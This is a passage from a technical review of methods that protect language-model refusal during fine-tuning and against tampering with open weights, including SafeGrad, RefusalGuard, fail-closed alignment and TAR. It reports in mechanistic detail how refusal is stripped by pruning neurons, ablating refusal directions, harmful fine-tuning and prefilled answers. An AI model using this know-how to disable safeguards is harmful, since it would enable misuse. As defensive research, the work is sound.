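The simplest constraint is to freeze the weights that refusal depends on. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B-chat on small samples of Alpaca while freezing the weights with the highest safety scores. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
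| 9.6% | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 28.8% | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 48.1% | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 67.3% | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Freezing two-thirds of the model more than halved the attack success rate after training on 10 examples, but lowered it only from 0.94 to 0.89 after training on 100. With 100 test prompts, that five-point difference could be due to chance.

The 9.6% row is more informative because its frozen set should contain nearly all the weights whose deletion had disabled refusal, which came from roughly the top 5% by safety score. Freezing this set made no difference, even with 10 fine-tuning examples.

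The benefit of freezing 67% may come from slower learning overall rather than from protecting safety in particular. With fewer weights free to change, the model probably needs more than 10 examples to learn as much. Freezing the same number of randomly chosen weights would test this, as would measuring how well the model learned the Alpaca task.

### Whether training routes around frozen weights

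Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates alternative pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism. Suppose a frozen neuron adds 3 along the refusal direction on harmful prompts. Training can cancel this by making another neuron add −3. It can also change earlier weights so that the frozen neuron no longer activates, or later weights so that they stop responding to the refusal direction.

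However, the table could also have a simpler explanation, which is that ordinary fine-tuning never needed to change the safety-critical weights. In that case, freezing them does not force training to compensate by changing other weights.

To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could fine-tune a model without constraints, then restore only the safety-critical weights to their original values. If the model still failed to refuse, the changes to the other weights would have been enough to remove refusal. If refusal returned, but a separate run with the safety-critical weights frozen still lost it, that run must have changed the other weights in a different way that removed refusal. Researchers could locate those changes by undoing them one group of weights at a time and checking which groups bring refusal back.

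*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* offers indirect evidence that fine-tuning leaves much of the safety mechanism intact. It finds that the geometry of a model's loss on harmful content survives fine-tuning, and infers that safety behavior moves to less influential parts of weight space rather than disappearing. This differs slightly from a bypass, which would leave the old mechanism where it was but make it ineffective.

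### Projecting a finished update

Safe LoRA, a method from 2024, restricts the direction of the weight change instead of choosing weights to freeze. It needs no safety data and no further training, only the weights of the base model and of its aligned version. For each matrix, it takes the same alignment update that Ponkshe and colleagues studied, V = W(aligned) − W(base), and uses it to build a second matrix,

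C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖,

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. If the LoRA update BA and its transformed version CBA have a cosine similarity below a chosen threshold, Safe LoRA replaces BA with CBA. Otherwise it leaves the update alone.

C is only loosely a projection. It multiplies an update's component along each of V's output directions by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is the singular value of V for that direction. For example, if V has singular values of 0.8 and 0.6, ‖V‖ is 1, and an update of (1, 1) along the two directions becomes (0.64, 0.36). If V had full rank, an exact projection onto its output directions would leave every update unchanged.

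These factors average ‖V‖/d over all d output directions, so in a layer with 4,096 outputs, C shrinks most updates drastically unless ‖V‖ is very large. Ponkshe and colleagues found that merely shrinking an update can look like selective filtering, so part of Safe LoRA's benefit may come from undoing some of the fine-tuning. Their doubts about whether alignment directions are specific to safety also apply to V.

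Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, tested Safe LoRA on four models and four tasks with checkable answers. They tried several LoRA settings and kept the most accurate version of each model. They then used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, to classify the answers to 1,840 unsafe prompts. The table gives the results for the two larger models, which had harm rates of 5.1% (Llama) and 6.8% (Qwen) before fine-tuning.

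| Task | Model | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, Safe LoRA | Harmful answers, LoRA | Harmful answers, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5% | 67.8% | 6.9% | 3.2% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | Qwen3-8B | 76.8% | 81.6% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| Science with reasoning | Llama-3.1-8B | 74.1% | 69.9% | 3.6% | 6.7% |
| Science with reasoning | Qwen3-8B | 77.7% | 75.9% | 5.7% | 9.7% |
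| Multiple-choice science (ARC) | Llama-3.1-8B | 85.6% | 85.6% | 6.5% | 5.2% |
| Multiple-choice science (ARC) | Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 91.8% | 35.8% | 18.6% |
| Yes/no reading questions (BoolQ) | Llama-3.1-8B | 90.8% | 90.7% | 7.8% | 10.0% |
| Yes/no reading questions (BoolQ) | Qwen3-8B | 91.3% | 90.9% | 7.1% | 8.2% |

Safe LoRA reduced harmful answers in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and task and increased them in the other 5. Accuracy fell in 11 of the 16. On the science task with reasoning, both larger models were less accurate and more harmful than with plain LoRA.

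When the researchers instead chose the least harmful Safe LoRA version, it was safer than plain LoRA in 15 of the 16 cases. This comparison is biased toward Safe LoRA because they still chose the plain LoRA version for accuracy.

The largest apparent gains are the least reliable. Training on ARC made some Qwen models answer every prompt with a single letter, including the safety prompts, and Llama Guard labeled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. Safe LoRA lowered the measured harm of Qwen3-4B on this task from 48.7% to 5.7%, but much of that drop probably occurred because the model went back to answering in coherent sentences.

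### Correcting each gradient step

Safe LoRA acts once, after training, while other methods correct every training step. Let g be the gradient of the task loss and s the gradient of a safety loss, such as the negative log-likelihood of refusals of harmful requests. A step of −ηg, where η is the learning rate, changes the safety loss by about −η(g·s). When g·s is negative, a step that reduces the task loss also makes refusals less likely. *NeuronGuard* finds such conflicts in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps.

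*SafeGrad* (2025) removes the conflicting part of the task gradient whenever this happens:

g′ = g − (g·s / s·s) s

For example, let the task gradient be g = (2, −6) and the safety gradient be s = (1, 2). Then g·s = −10 and s·s = 5, so g′ = g + 2s = (4, −2), which is perpendicular to s. A small step along −g′ leaves the safety loss unchanged to first order and still lowers the task loss, though only half as fast as −g would at the same learning rate. The method adds the safety gradient to the task gradient with a weight, here 2, that it recalculates at every step.

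*NeuronGuard* corrects one of the two gradients, chosen at random, so that the same objective is not always compromised. In this example, if it then adds the corrected gradient to the other one, correcting g lowers the safety loss by 5η, but correcting s raises it by 7.5η. The method therefore does not guarantee that safety is preserved at every step.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, combine gradient correction with localization. They find that safety gradients lie in a low-rank subspace, that gradients from useful tasks spread over many more directions, and that the two often oppose each other. Their method, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), removes only the components of the task gradient g that conflict with the safety subspace. If the columns of U form an orthonormal basis for that subspace, any conflict lies in UUᵀg, and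 SPF leaves the rest of g unchanged.

SPF requires that the model can learn the new task without moving against the directions in the subspace, which is easier when there are few of them. The subspace can serve other purposes besides safety. Zhang, Hu and colleagues prove that the task loss still converges and that the drift in safety stays bounded. In their experiments, SPF maintained task performance and recovered nearly all of the original model's safety, even when the fine-tuning was adversarial. They can estimate the main safety direction from one example, which reduces the computation the method needs.

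Using the gradient of the safety loss also avoids the weakness of Nadaf's gradient projection, which left training free to change the inputs to existing weights. The safety gradient accounts for those changes because it measures how every weight affects the answer.

The protection is only approximate. A step perpendicular to s can still raise the safety loss through curvature, and these small increases can accumulate. The Adam optimizer causes another problem if the correction is applied before Adam rescales the update. Adam's first step roughly follows the sign of each coordinate, so it turns the corrected update (4, −2) into (1, −1). The dot product of (1, −1) with s is −1, so the step makes refusals less likely.

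Gradient correction tries to prevent further damage to safety, while *SPARD* (2026) can also correct damage that has already accumulated. It takes an ordinary step on the task, then moves the weights back into a region where a linear approximation of the safety loss stays below a threshold. The threshold can be the model's average safety loss before fine-tuning. If a step leaves the loss 0.2 above the threshold and the safety gradient has length 2, the shortest correction moves the weights 0.1 against that gradient.

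### Penalizing movement in the refusal subspace

*RefusalGuard* constrains activations instead of weights. Before training, it finds a refusal cone at each layer it plans to edit and computes the projection P onto the subspace that the cone spans. It then keeps the original model fixed and learns small edits to its activations, using an existing technique called ReFT (representation fine-tuning). At selected layers and token positions, an activation h becomes

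h̃ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh),

where R and W are thin matrices and b is a vector, all of them learned. The training objective is

task loss + λ × average of ‖P(h̃ − h)‖².

The penalty grows with the size of the part of each edit that lies in the refusal subspace. If that subspace consists of the first two of three coordinates, an edit of (0.3, 0.4, 1.2) incurs a penalty of 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25, and the 1.2 adds nothing. The penalty does not depend on whether an edit strengthens or weakens refusal.

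*RefusalGuard* compares this method with LoRA. In the table, ASR is the average over three safety benchmarks. Accuracy is for the training task, except in the last row, where it is for GSM8K.

| Model | Training data | ASR, LoRA | ASR, RefusalGuard | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | School maths (GSM8K) | 42.3% | 6.0% | 78.0% | 74.3% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | School maths (GSM8K) | 36.3% | 4.2% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
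| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Medical questions | 35.3% | 4.6% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | General instructions | 37.0% | 5.1% | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 10 harmful examples | 71.5% | 1.6% | 76.0% | 67.0% |

During fine-tuning on harmless data, the method prevented most of the loss of safety but lowered accuracy by about two to four percentage points. The drop was larger after fine-tuning on harmful examples, at nine points on GSM8K.

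These comparisons don't isolate the penalty's effect. LoRA changes how whole matrices act on every token, whereas RefusalGuard leaves those matrices unchanged and edits activations only at selected places. A model might keep its refusal behavior simply because such edits are more limited.

A separate test varied the penalty weight λ and kept everything else the same. Without the penalty, the ASR in LLaMA-3.1-8B rose from 7% to 41%, so leaving the original weights fixed does not protect refusal by itself. With λ = 0.1, the ASR was 12% and the utility score fell only from 0.781 to 0.772. With λ = 0.5, the ASR stayed at 7% and utility fell to 0.749.

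It is less clear whether the penalty would work for ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, so activations can shift at every layer, and the penalty would have to compare them with activations from a stored copy of the original model. Later layers could also stop responding to the refusal directions once their weights change, and a penalty on earlier activations would not detect this.

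*RefusalGuard* also computes the penalty only on the fine-tuning data, so an edit that stays out of the refusal subspace on maths problems could still enter it on a request for malware. The design offers some protection because an edit can write only along the rows of R. If training makes those rows perpendicular to the refusal subspace, the edit cannot write to that subspace on any prompt, but later layers could still convert what it writes into a change along a refusal direction.

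### Comparing defenses under one protocol

Each of these methods looks good in its own paper's experiments, but those experiments use different models, data and judges. Seth and colleagues' library, SafeTune, runs many defenses under one protocol. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned four models for one pass through harmless data in up to five subjects, giving 16 combinations of model and subject. The mean refusal rate on harmful requests fell in 15 of them. Training on maths lowered it by at most 5.6 percentage points, while training on code lowered it by 0.3 points in Qwen3-4B and 64.5 in Llama-3.2-3B. A defense tested only on maths may therefore have had little loss of refusal to prevent.

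The next table compares SafeGrad with two repairs applied after fine-tuning. Task arithmetic adds a weight change from separate safety training, and negative preference optimization (NPO) trains the fine-tuned model to make harmful answers less likely.

| Model and training data | Original refusal rate | No defense | Task arithmetic | SafeGrad | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
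| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

SafeGrad kept refusal high in all four cases and even raised it above the original model's level, so the safety examples must have taught the model to refuse more. Training on the same examples without correcting the gradients would show how much the correction adds. A model that refuses everything would score high on refusal, but the Llama-3.1-8B models trained on maths and law with SafeGrad scored 8.9 and 10.1 points higher on tests of those subjects than the undefended versions. Safe LoRA matched the gain in maths.

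Seth and colleagues sometimes label the SafeGrad results "SafeGrad/Vaccine". Vaccine is a different defense that perturbs activations during training, so these results may not be evidence for gradient correction alone.

Several other defenses barely improved on undefended training and left refusal rates at or below 0.22 when Seth and colleagues tried them on other model families. These defenses include SPPFT, which freezes a run of layers identified as important for safety, and AsFT, which keeps updates close to the direction in which alignment changed the weights. Their failures fit the weak results from freezing individual weights. However, Seth and colleagues ran each configuration once, with fixed LoRA settings that might suit some methods better than others, and did not test RefusalGuard.

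### When the protected subspace goes out of date

A subspace found before training may not be the one that matters later. In Springer and colleagues' theory, the sensitive weight directions can rotate as the model changes, and measurements of activations also show movement. *RefusalGuard* reports that after 1,000 steps without the penalty, the refusal subspace in one layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B had an average cosine of 0.69 with the original. With the penalty, the subspace still rotated, but less, and the average cosine was 0.89.

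Finding the subspace again during training would only partly solve the problem, because a subspace found after refusal had weakened would describe the weakened version, and the constraint would protect that. *RefusalGuard* keeps its original subspace for this reason. Its fixed model makes this choice safer, because the layers that respond to refusal directions cannot change.

Methods that use a safety loss can avoid this dilemma. They can keep the same safety examples throughout, so the standard does not drift, while recomputing the gradient to identify which weight changes would currently increase the safety loss. *SPARD* makes this separation explicit by keeping a fixed threshold and updating the direction as the model changes. These methods require extra computation on safety examples during training, and their protection may not extend to kinds of harm the examples leave out.

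Correcting the gradient at each step is the best-supported choice for a developer who controls the training and has suitable safety data, especially when the weights will change a lot. RefusalGuard is a reasonable alternative when edits to activations are enough to learn the task, since its fixed subspace then remains close to the original. Safe LoRA is useful mainly when the fine-tuning is already finished and no safety data is available, but its results are uneven, so the developer has to test both safety and accuracy afterward. Freezing safety-critical weights helped only when the model trained on very few examples and most of it was frozen.

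## Training models whose safety resists tampering

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and change them freely. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, describe this as a game. The developer first releases a safe and useful model, and an adversary with full access to the weights then tries to make it unsafe using limited computation. The limit excludes adversaries with enough computation to repeat a large share of the original pretraining, since they could train their own model without safeguards.

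The adversary can attack refusal in three ways. Deleting neurons or weights removes parts of the mechanism. Projecting a refusal direction out of the activations leaves those parts in place but suppresses their output along that direction. Retraining can change every weight. A defense against one of these attacks may not work against the others, so each needs its own test. Many researchers also test prompts written to defeat refusal, which require no access to the weights but can also suppress activations along the refusal direction.

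### Blocking refusal directions one after another

A fail-closed firewall blocks all traffic when it breaks down, while a fail-open one lets everything through. By this standard, *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* argues, ordinary chat models are fail-open. Several directions can control refusal, but removing one is enough to stop it. The paper's training method tries to make the other directions work as genuine backups. It repeats three steps, ten times in the main experiments:

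1. Search the current model for a direction that controls refusal, using the optimization method of Wollschläger and colleagues.
2. Build a projection that removes this direction and every direction found in earlier rounds.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful prompts while the projection acts on all layers and token positions. On harmless prompts, leave the activations alone and keep the model's output probabilities close to the original ones.

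For example, suppose a harmful prompt produces the activation (5, 2, 1), and the first search finds that refusal depends on the first coordinate. The projection changes the activation to (0, 2, 1), so the model has to learn to refuse using the other two coordinates. If it learns to use the second, the next round blocks both the first and second, leaving (0, 0, 1). Blocking only the newest direction would leave (5, 0, 1), and the model could rely on the first coordinate again.

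The researchers tested five models with six kinds of adversarial prompt. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmless but harmful-sounding prompts that the model answered, and a conversation score out of 10.

| Model | ASR, before | ASR, after | Harmless prompts answered, before | Harmless prompts answered, after | Conversation, before | Conversation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
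| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 72% | 46% | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% | 0.5% | 98% | 92% | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% | 1.1% | 98% | 88% | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% | 4.6% | 100% | 76% | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5% | 1.1% | 94% | 96% | 7.0 | 7.1 |

The overall attack success rate was 1.6%. The closest alternative was latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's activations to provoke harmful answers and trains the model to resist. Its rate was 2.1%, and the difference could be due to chance. However, it takes over five times as much computation per training step, and its models answered fewer harmless prompts.

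Two of the models still refuse a considerable share of harmless prompts. The true share may be higher than the one in the table, because the training data included 200 prompts from the same collection as the 50 test prompts.

### Whether the backups work

In Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions found during training raised the attack success rate on plain harmful requests only from 0% to 1%. In a variant that blocked just the newest direction in each round, removing all ten raised it to 97%. Removing the directions shows whether a model has backups, but finding many of them does not, since both variants learned several that could induce refusal when added.

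An adversary would search for new directions instead of using the developer's list. When the researchers removed directions found by difference-in-means or by optimization, the ASR averaged 2.5% over four trained models, compared with about 75% for the originals. In Llama 3 8B, removing a direction found by optimization still gave an ASR of 17%. The researchers removed only one direction at a time in these tests, so they did not measure the effect of searching for several new directions.

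Training against direction removal also partly protected models against neuron removal. The researchers applied Wei and colleagues' set-difference procedure, with Wanda scores and a range of cutoffs. In three of the four original models, the attack success rate (ASR) reached 85% with less than an 8% loss of accuracy. The trained versions lost about 19% of their accuracy before the ASR first exceeded 85%. In the trained Llama 3 8B, the ASR was 78% after accuracy had fallen by nearly 25%.

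A model damaged that much may have few capabilities left to misuse. Llama 3 8B started at 61% on tests where guessing gives about 38%, so a fall of 25 percentage points would put it at about chance, while a relative fall of 25% would leave it at 46%. The researchers measured ASR by string matching here, so incoherent answers may also have inflated it.

Protection carried over less well when someone else began the model's answer with words of agreement. Across the five models and several lengths of opening, the ASR fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. Three models stayed at or below 5.5%, but Llama 3 8B, which had the lowest ASR on adversarial prompts, still complied in 83.5% to 87.5% of cases. Its ten directions evidently have most of their effect before the answer starts. The experiments did not include retraining.

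### Switching off refusal neurons during training

Three other methods from 2026 apply the same idea to neurons. Each trains a model to refuse while its main refusal neurons are switched off, then switches them back on before release. The methods differ in how they choose the neurons and in whether the choice changes during training.

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, call their method distributed safety alignment (DSA). They score each MLP neuron by how much switching it off should raise the loss on refusals:

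score = average of max(0, −a × ∂L/∂a),

where a is the neuron's activation. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of −0.3 contributes 0.6. With a gradient of +0.3 it contributes nothing, because switching it off should make refusal more likely. This resembles the signed score that Orgad and colleagues use for weights. Here, though, setting negative values to zero before averaging prevents supporting and opposing effects from cancelling out.

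DSA trains only the MLP weights and keeps the 8,000 highest-scoring neurons off throughout training. It also switches off a random 15% of the other neurons, drawing a new set for each token, so that refusal does not become concentrated in another small group.

*NeuronGuard* instead selects neurons in each layer with a probe that separates harmful from harmless prompts, and repeats the selection every 200 training steps. It trains the model to refuse harmful prompts both with and without the selected neurons, and adds a loss term that penalizes differences between the model's output probabilities in the two conditions. The method runs while the developer is training the model for another task.

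Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, make one list of neurons based on activations from closely matched harmful and harmless prompts. They switch off the most important neurons first, then the rest gradually as training proceeds. Meanwhile, preference training on 1,000 pairs of answers rebuilds refusal elsewhere in the model. Switching off all the listed neurons at the start would leave a damaged model that needs more data to recover.

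The next table shows how the models responded to neuron removal. DSA and *NeuronGuard* report an attack success rate, while *Addition by Subtraction* reports a mean harm score from 0 to 1. The removal methods also differ, so the table doesn't rank the defenses.

| Defense | Model | Original, neurons removed | Defended, neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 3% |
| DSA | Llama-3.2-3B | 56% | 2% |
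| NeuronGuard | Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | 4% |
| NeuronGuard | Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 2% |
| Addition by Subtraction | Llama-3-8B | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| Addition by Subtraction | Gemma-2-2B | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Addition by Subtraction | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| Addition by Subtraction | Qwen3-4B | 0.89 | 0.44 |

DSA did not work on every model. The defended version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, which accepts images, gave harmful answers to 182 of 313 unsafe image requests before any neurons were removed and to 231 afterward.

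### How much the switched-off neurons contribute

All three methods also give the model more safety training, which could explain part of the improvement. The size of that part differs between the studies. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with partial versions of their method, one of which was ordinary fine-tuning. After pruning, these versions gave between 21 and 38 harmful answers to 313 requests, compared with 9 for the full method and 279 for the original model. Even ordinary fine-tuning therefore accounted for most of the improvement.

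The other two studies found a larger benefit from switching off the right neurons. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested Gemma-2-2B under the removal method they had trained against. The original model had a harm score of 0.71. Preference training alone lowered it to 0.52, and switching off random neurons lowered it to 0.50. Switching off all the listed neurons at once lowered it to 0.38, and switching them off gradually lowered it to 0.23.

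In *NeuronGuard*'s tests on Llama, the attack success rate was 71% with refusal training alone. Switching off neurons without penalizing differences in output did not help, as the rate was 78%. With every component, the rate was 4%.

The studies also disagree about whether one list of neurons is enough for all of training. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko saw no need to search for neurons again during training. When *NeuronGuard* used a fixed list, the attack success rate after neuron removal rose from 4% to 29%. A fixed list might explain why *Addition by Subtraction* left higher harm scores in two models when the adversary chose neurons by a different method, but the studies used different models and training data.

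Stronger versions of the same attack were modestly more effective. Tripling the rounds of neuron removal raised the harm score of the Llama-3-8B model trained with *Addition by Subtraction* from 0.11 to 0.25, and the other three models ended between 0.27 and 0.39. *NeuronGuard* kept the attack success rate at 9% when the adversary repeatedly searched for new neurons, and at 5% when the search used nonlinear classifiers.

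Those tests may overstate *NeuronGuard*'s robustness, because both the defense and its adversaries chose neurons by how well they distinguish harmful prompts. Wei and colleagues found that probes did not reliably identify what refusal depends on in Llama 2. An adversary who ranked neurons by their effect on the answer could find a different set.

*NeuronGuard* also proves that covering safety neurons in training lowers an upper bound on the ASR, provided that switching off the neurons changes the model's output only slightly. For example, suppose a layer has 20 safety neurons, an adversary can exploit each with probability 0.1, and exploiting one is enough. The chance of success is then 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If training covers 16 of the neurons and the adversary can no longer exploit them, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. However, a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a lower ASR. The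 proof also assumes that the adversary cannot exploit the covered neurons, although the released model uses them again.

Losses in utility were mostly small. DSA's models matched or exceeded the originals on general tests, probably helped by the reasoning examples in their training data. They also kept these abilities after neuron removal, so their low ASR was not due to incoherent output. *NeuronGuard* lowered accuracy by one to four percentage points on most of its training tasks, but by seven on school maths in Qwen2.5-7B. *Addition by Subtraction* changed MMLU scores by −3.2 to +0.7 points, and refusals of harmless prompts rose in only one of the four models, from 2% to 4%.

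### Many neurons, one direction

Training can spread refusal over more neurons without spreading it over more directions. If training makes a thousand more neurons write along the original refusal direction, deleting a few of them changes little, but projecting out that one direction still removes the contribution of them all.

This may have happened in one of the two models that Xie and colleagues tested with attacks not used in DSA training. The table shows the share of 313 harmful requests that each model answered.

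| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B, original | Qwen2.5-7B, DSA | Llama-3.2-3B, original | Llama-3.2-3B, DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | 76% | 3% | 97% | 5% |
| Weight pruning | 28% | 1% | 97% | 3% |
| Removing the refusal direction | 96% | 92% | 42% | 5% |

DSA made Qwen highly resistant to pruning but left it with almost no resistance to the removal of one direction. Xie and colleagues describe the method as "competitive" on the direction-removal test, but only the Llama result supports that description.

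*Addition by Subtraction* transferred better than DSA. Removing a refusal direction from its four models gave harm scores of 0.05 to 0.30, compared with 0.57 to 0.80 for the original models. It may have transferred better because Dashtbani and Dmitrienko trained nearly the whole model, including attention, while DSA could change only the MLPs. That explanation is a guess, because they also used preference training and different models.

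The coverage of these tests is uneven:

| Defense | Neuron removal | Removal of a refusal direction | Harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-closed alignment | More resistant | More resistant | Not tested |
| DSA | Much more resistant | Depends on the model | Not tested |
| NeuronGuard | Much more resistant | Not tested | Not tested |
| Addition by Subtraction | More resistant | More resistant | Not tested |

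Dashtbani and Dmitrienko explicitly exclude adversarial fine-tuning from their threat model. *NeuronGuard* fine-tunes its models on harmless tasks, but the developer controls that training and the defense runs throughout, so the results do not show what would happen if someone else continued the training without the defense.

### Why redundancy might not slow retraining

A simple calculation shows why this gap matters. Suppose several parts of a model each add 1 to a refusal signal, and the model refuses as long as the total exceeds 0.5. An adversary who deletes parts has to find and remove all of them, so the work grows with the number of parts. An adversary who uses gradient descent doesn't need to locate them, because the gradient reaches every part that affects the answer. If each training step lowers every contribution by 0.1, the model stops refusing within ten steps, however many parts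 there are.

| Parts that support refusal | Deletions needed | Training steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 |

Going from one part to a hundred makes deletion a hundred times harder but only doubles the number of training steps.

Real backups, which stay inactive until the main mechanism fails, might hold up better than this. The gradient would barely change them at first, so retraining might have to weaken the defenses one at a time. Fail-closed alignment offers a hint of this in Llama 3 8B. The first five directions it found were active on harmful prompts and the last five were not, though adding some of the ten could still induce refusal. The researchers suspect that later rounds taught the model to refuse in nonlinear ways that a search for directions misses.

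Fail-closed alignment also works when the developer trains only a LoRA update with about 5% as many weights as the model. Subtracting that update would restore the original model exactly, so a low-rank change can undo the defense. Only experiments can show how quickly ordinary fine-tuning would find a change with the same effect.

### Training against simulated fine-tuning

Tamirisa and colleagues made retraining part of the developer's own training. Their method, tampering attack resistance (TAR), starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. At each step it fine-tunes a temporary copy as an adversary might, measures how unsafe the copy has become, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would do less damage. The objective is

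λ₁ × average over attacks of L_safety(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_utility(θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights and the two λs set the balance. The utility term asks the model to keep predicting ordinary text well and to keep its activations on that text close to those of the starting model.

Calculating exactly how a change in θ would alter the outcome of a whole fine-tuning run would take too much compute, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. If a weight starts at 2.0 and the attack moves it to 1.5, TAR computes the gradient of the safety loss at 1.5 and applies it to the weight at 2.0.

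Tamper resistance depends heavily on the choice of safety loss. Tamirisa and colleagues had the most success rewarding high entropy after the attack, which means that the attacked copy of the model spreads its probability over many possible next words. This eventually hindered the simulated adversary throughout the attack. When they instead trained the model to maximize the adversary's own training loss, it learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few steps, but the adversary soon recovered.

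They applied this to dangerous knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using multiple-choice questions as a proxy for expertise in three subjects. The comparison method, RMU, removes knowledge by altering a model's activations but is not designed to withstand retraining. The scores after retraining are averages over 24 to 26 different fine-tuning attacks, and random guessing would give 25%.

| Subject | No safeguard | RMU, before retraining | RMU, after | TAR, before retraining | TAR, after |
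|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

Retraining restored 86% of the biosecurity accuracy that RMU had removed, but only 17% of what TAR had removed. But TAR also reduced accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, from about 68% to 57%.

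TAR was much less effective at protecting refusal. After five fine-tuning attacks, the average attack success rate was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary chat model, and the conversation score before any attack fell from 8.1 to 6.3. Training may partly explain the weaker result, because the refusal version received less than a seventh as many steps and put much less weight on tamper resistance. The tasks also differ, because a model that refuses still has the knowledge to answer, so an adversary only has to stop it from refusing.

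### Turning harmful representations into noise

*Representation Noising* (2024) introduces RepNoise, a method meant to remove the information that an adversary would want to recover. It is designed for the case where the developer loses all control once someone else has the weights. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes RepNoise's training objective as a combination of three aims: making the model worse at predicting harmful text, keeping it good at harmless tasks, and making its activations on harmful text look like random noise. RepNoise applies the last aim layer by layer, because information that survived in one layer could help an adversary rebuild the rest.

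If a released model's activations are the same random noise whatever the harmful text contains, later layers cannot use them to write a specific answer. But retraining can change the weights that produce those activations, and if earlier weights still hold the knowledge, retraining may reconnect them to the later layers. *Representation Noising* claims protection against "in-distribution" attacks, in which the adversary's data resembles the harmful data the developer used.

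After Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a RepNoise version of Llama-2-7B, its average attack success rate (ASR) was 74.5%, so the remaining protection was clearly weak. We can't tell from their comparison how much RepNoise helped, because the ordinary model was a Llama 3.

### Measuring durability

The RepNoise result illustrates a general problem with defenses against retraining. A developer can test only some of the ways an adversary might train the model, and the adversary can keep trying others. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues warned that evaluations can make such safeguards look more durable than they are.

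TAR resisted most of the attacks it was tested against, including some that used new data, but its protection varied when the fine-tuning differed from the kind simulated in training. Tamirisa and colleagues added some of their tests only after finding attacks that broke earlier versions of the method. They expect that developers can patch the remaining weaknesses in the same way. This is probably true of the known weaknesses, but patching them gives no assurance that the method will resist attacks not yet discovered.

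An average over attacks also understates the risk, because an adversary needs only one that works. If 22 attacks left biosecurity accuracy at 28% and four restored it to 70%, the average would be 34.5%, close to the 35.2% reported for TAR. Reporting the highest accuracy any attack reaches within a given amount of computation, and the data and computation needed to reach it, would be more informative.

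These measures could also test the newer redundancy methods. Researchers could take an ordinary model, a version trained with DSA or fail-closed alignment, and a control trained on the same extra safety data with nothing switched off. They would then retrain all three on increasing amounts of harmful data. If redundancy helps, the adversary should need noticeably more harmful data to reach the same harm score in the redundant model than in the control.

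### Removing knowledge before pretraining

RMU, TAR and RepNoise are all meant to disable something the model has already learned. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead proposes filtering the pretraining data so that the model never learns it, and reports that this builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models.

Filtered models are likely to resist retraining better. When a model has merely stopped using some knowledge, a few examples may be enough to make it use that knowledge again. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning often adds only a thin "wrapper" around existing abilities, which further training can remove. A filtered model lacks the underlying knowledge, so an adversary has to obtain the missing material and train the model on enough of it.

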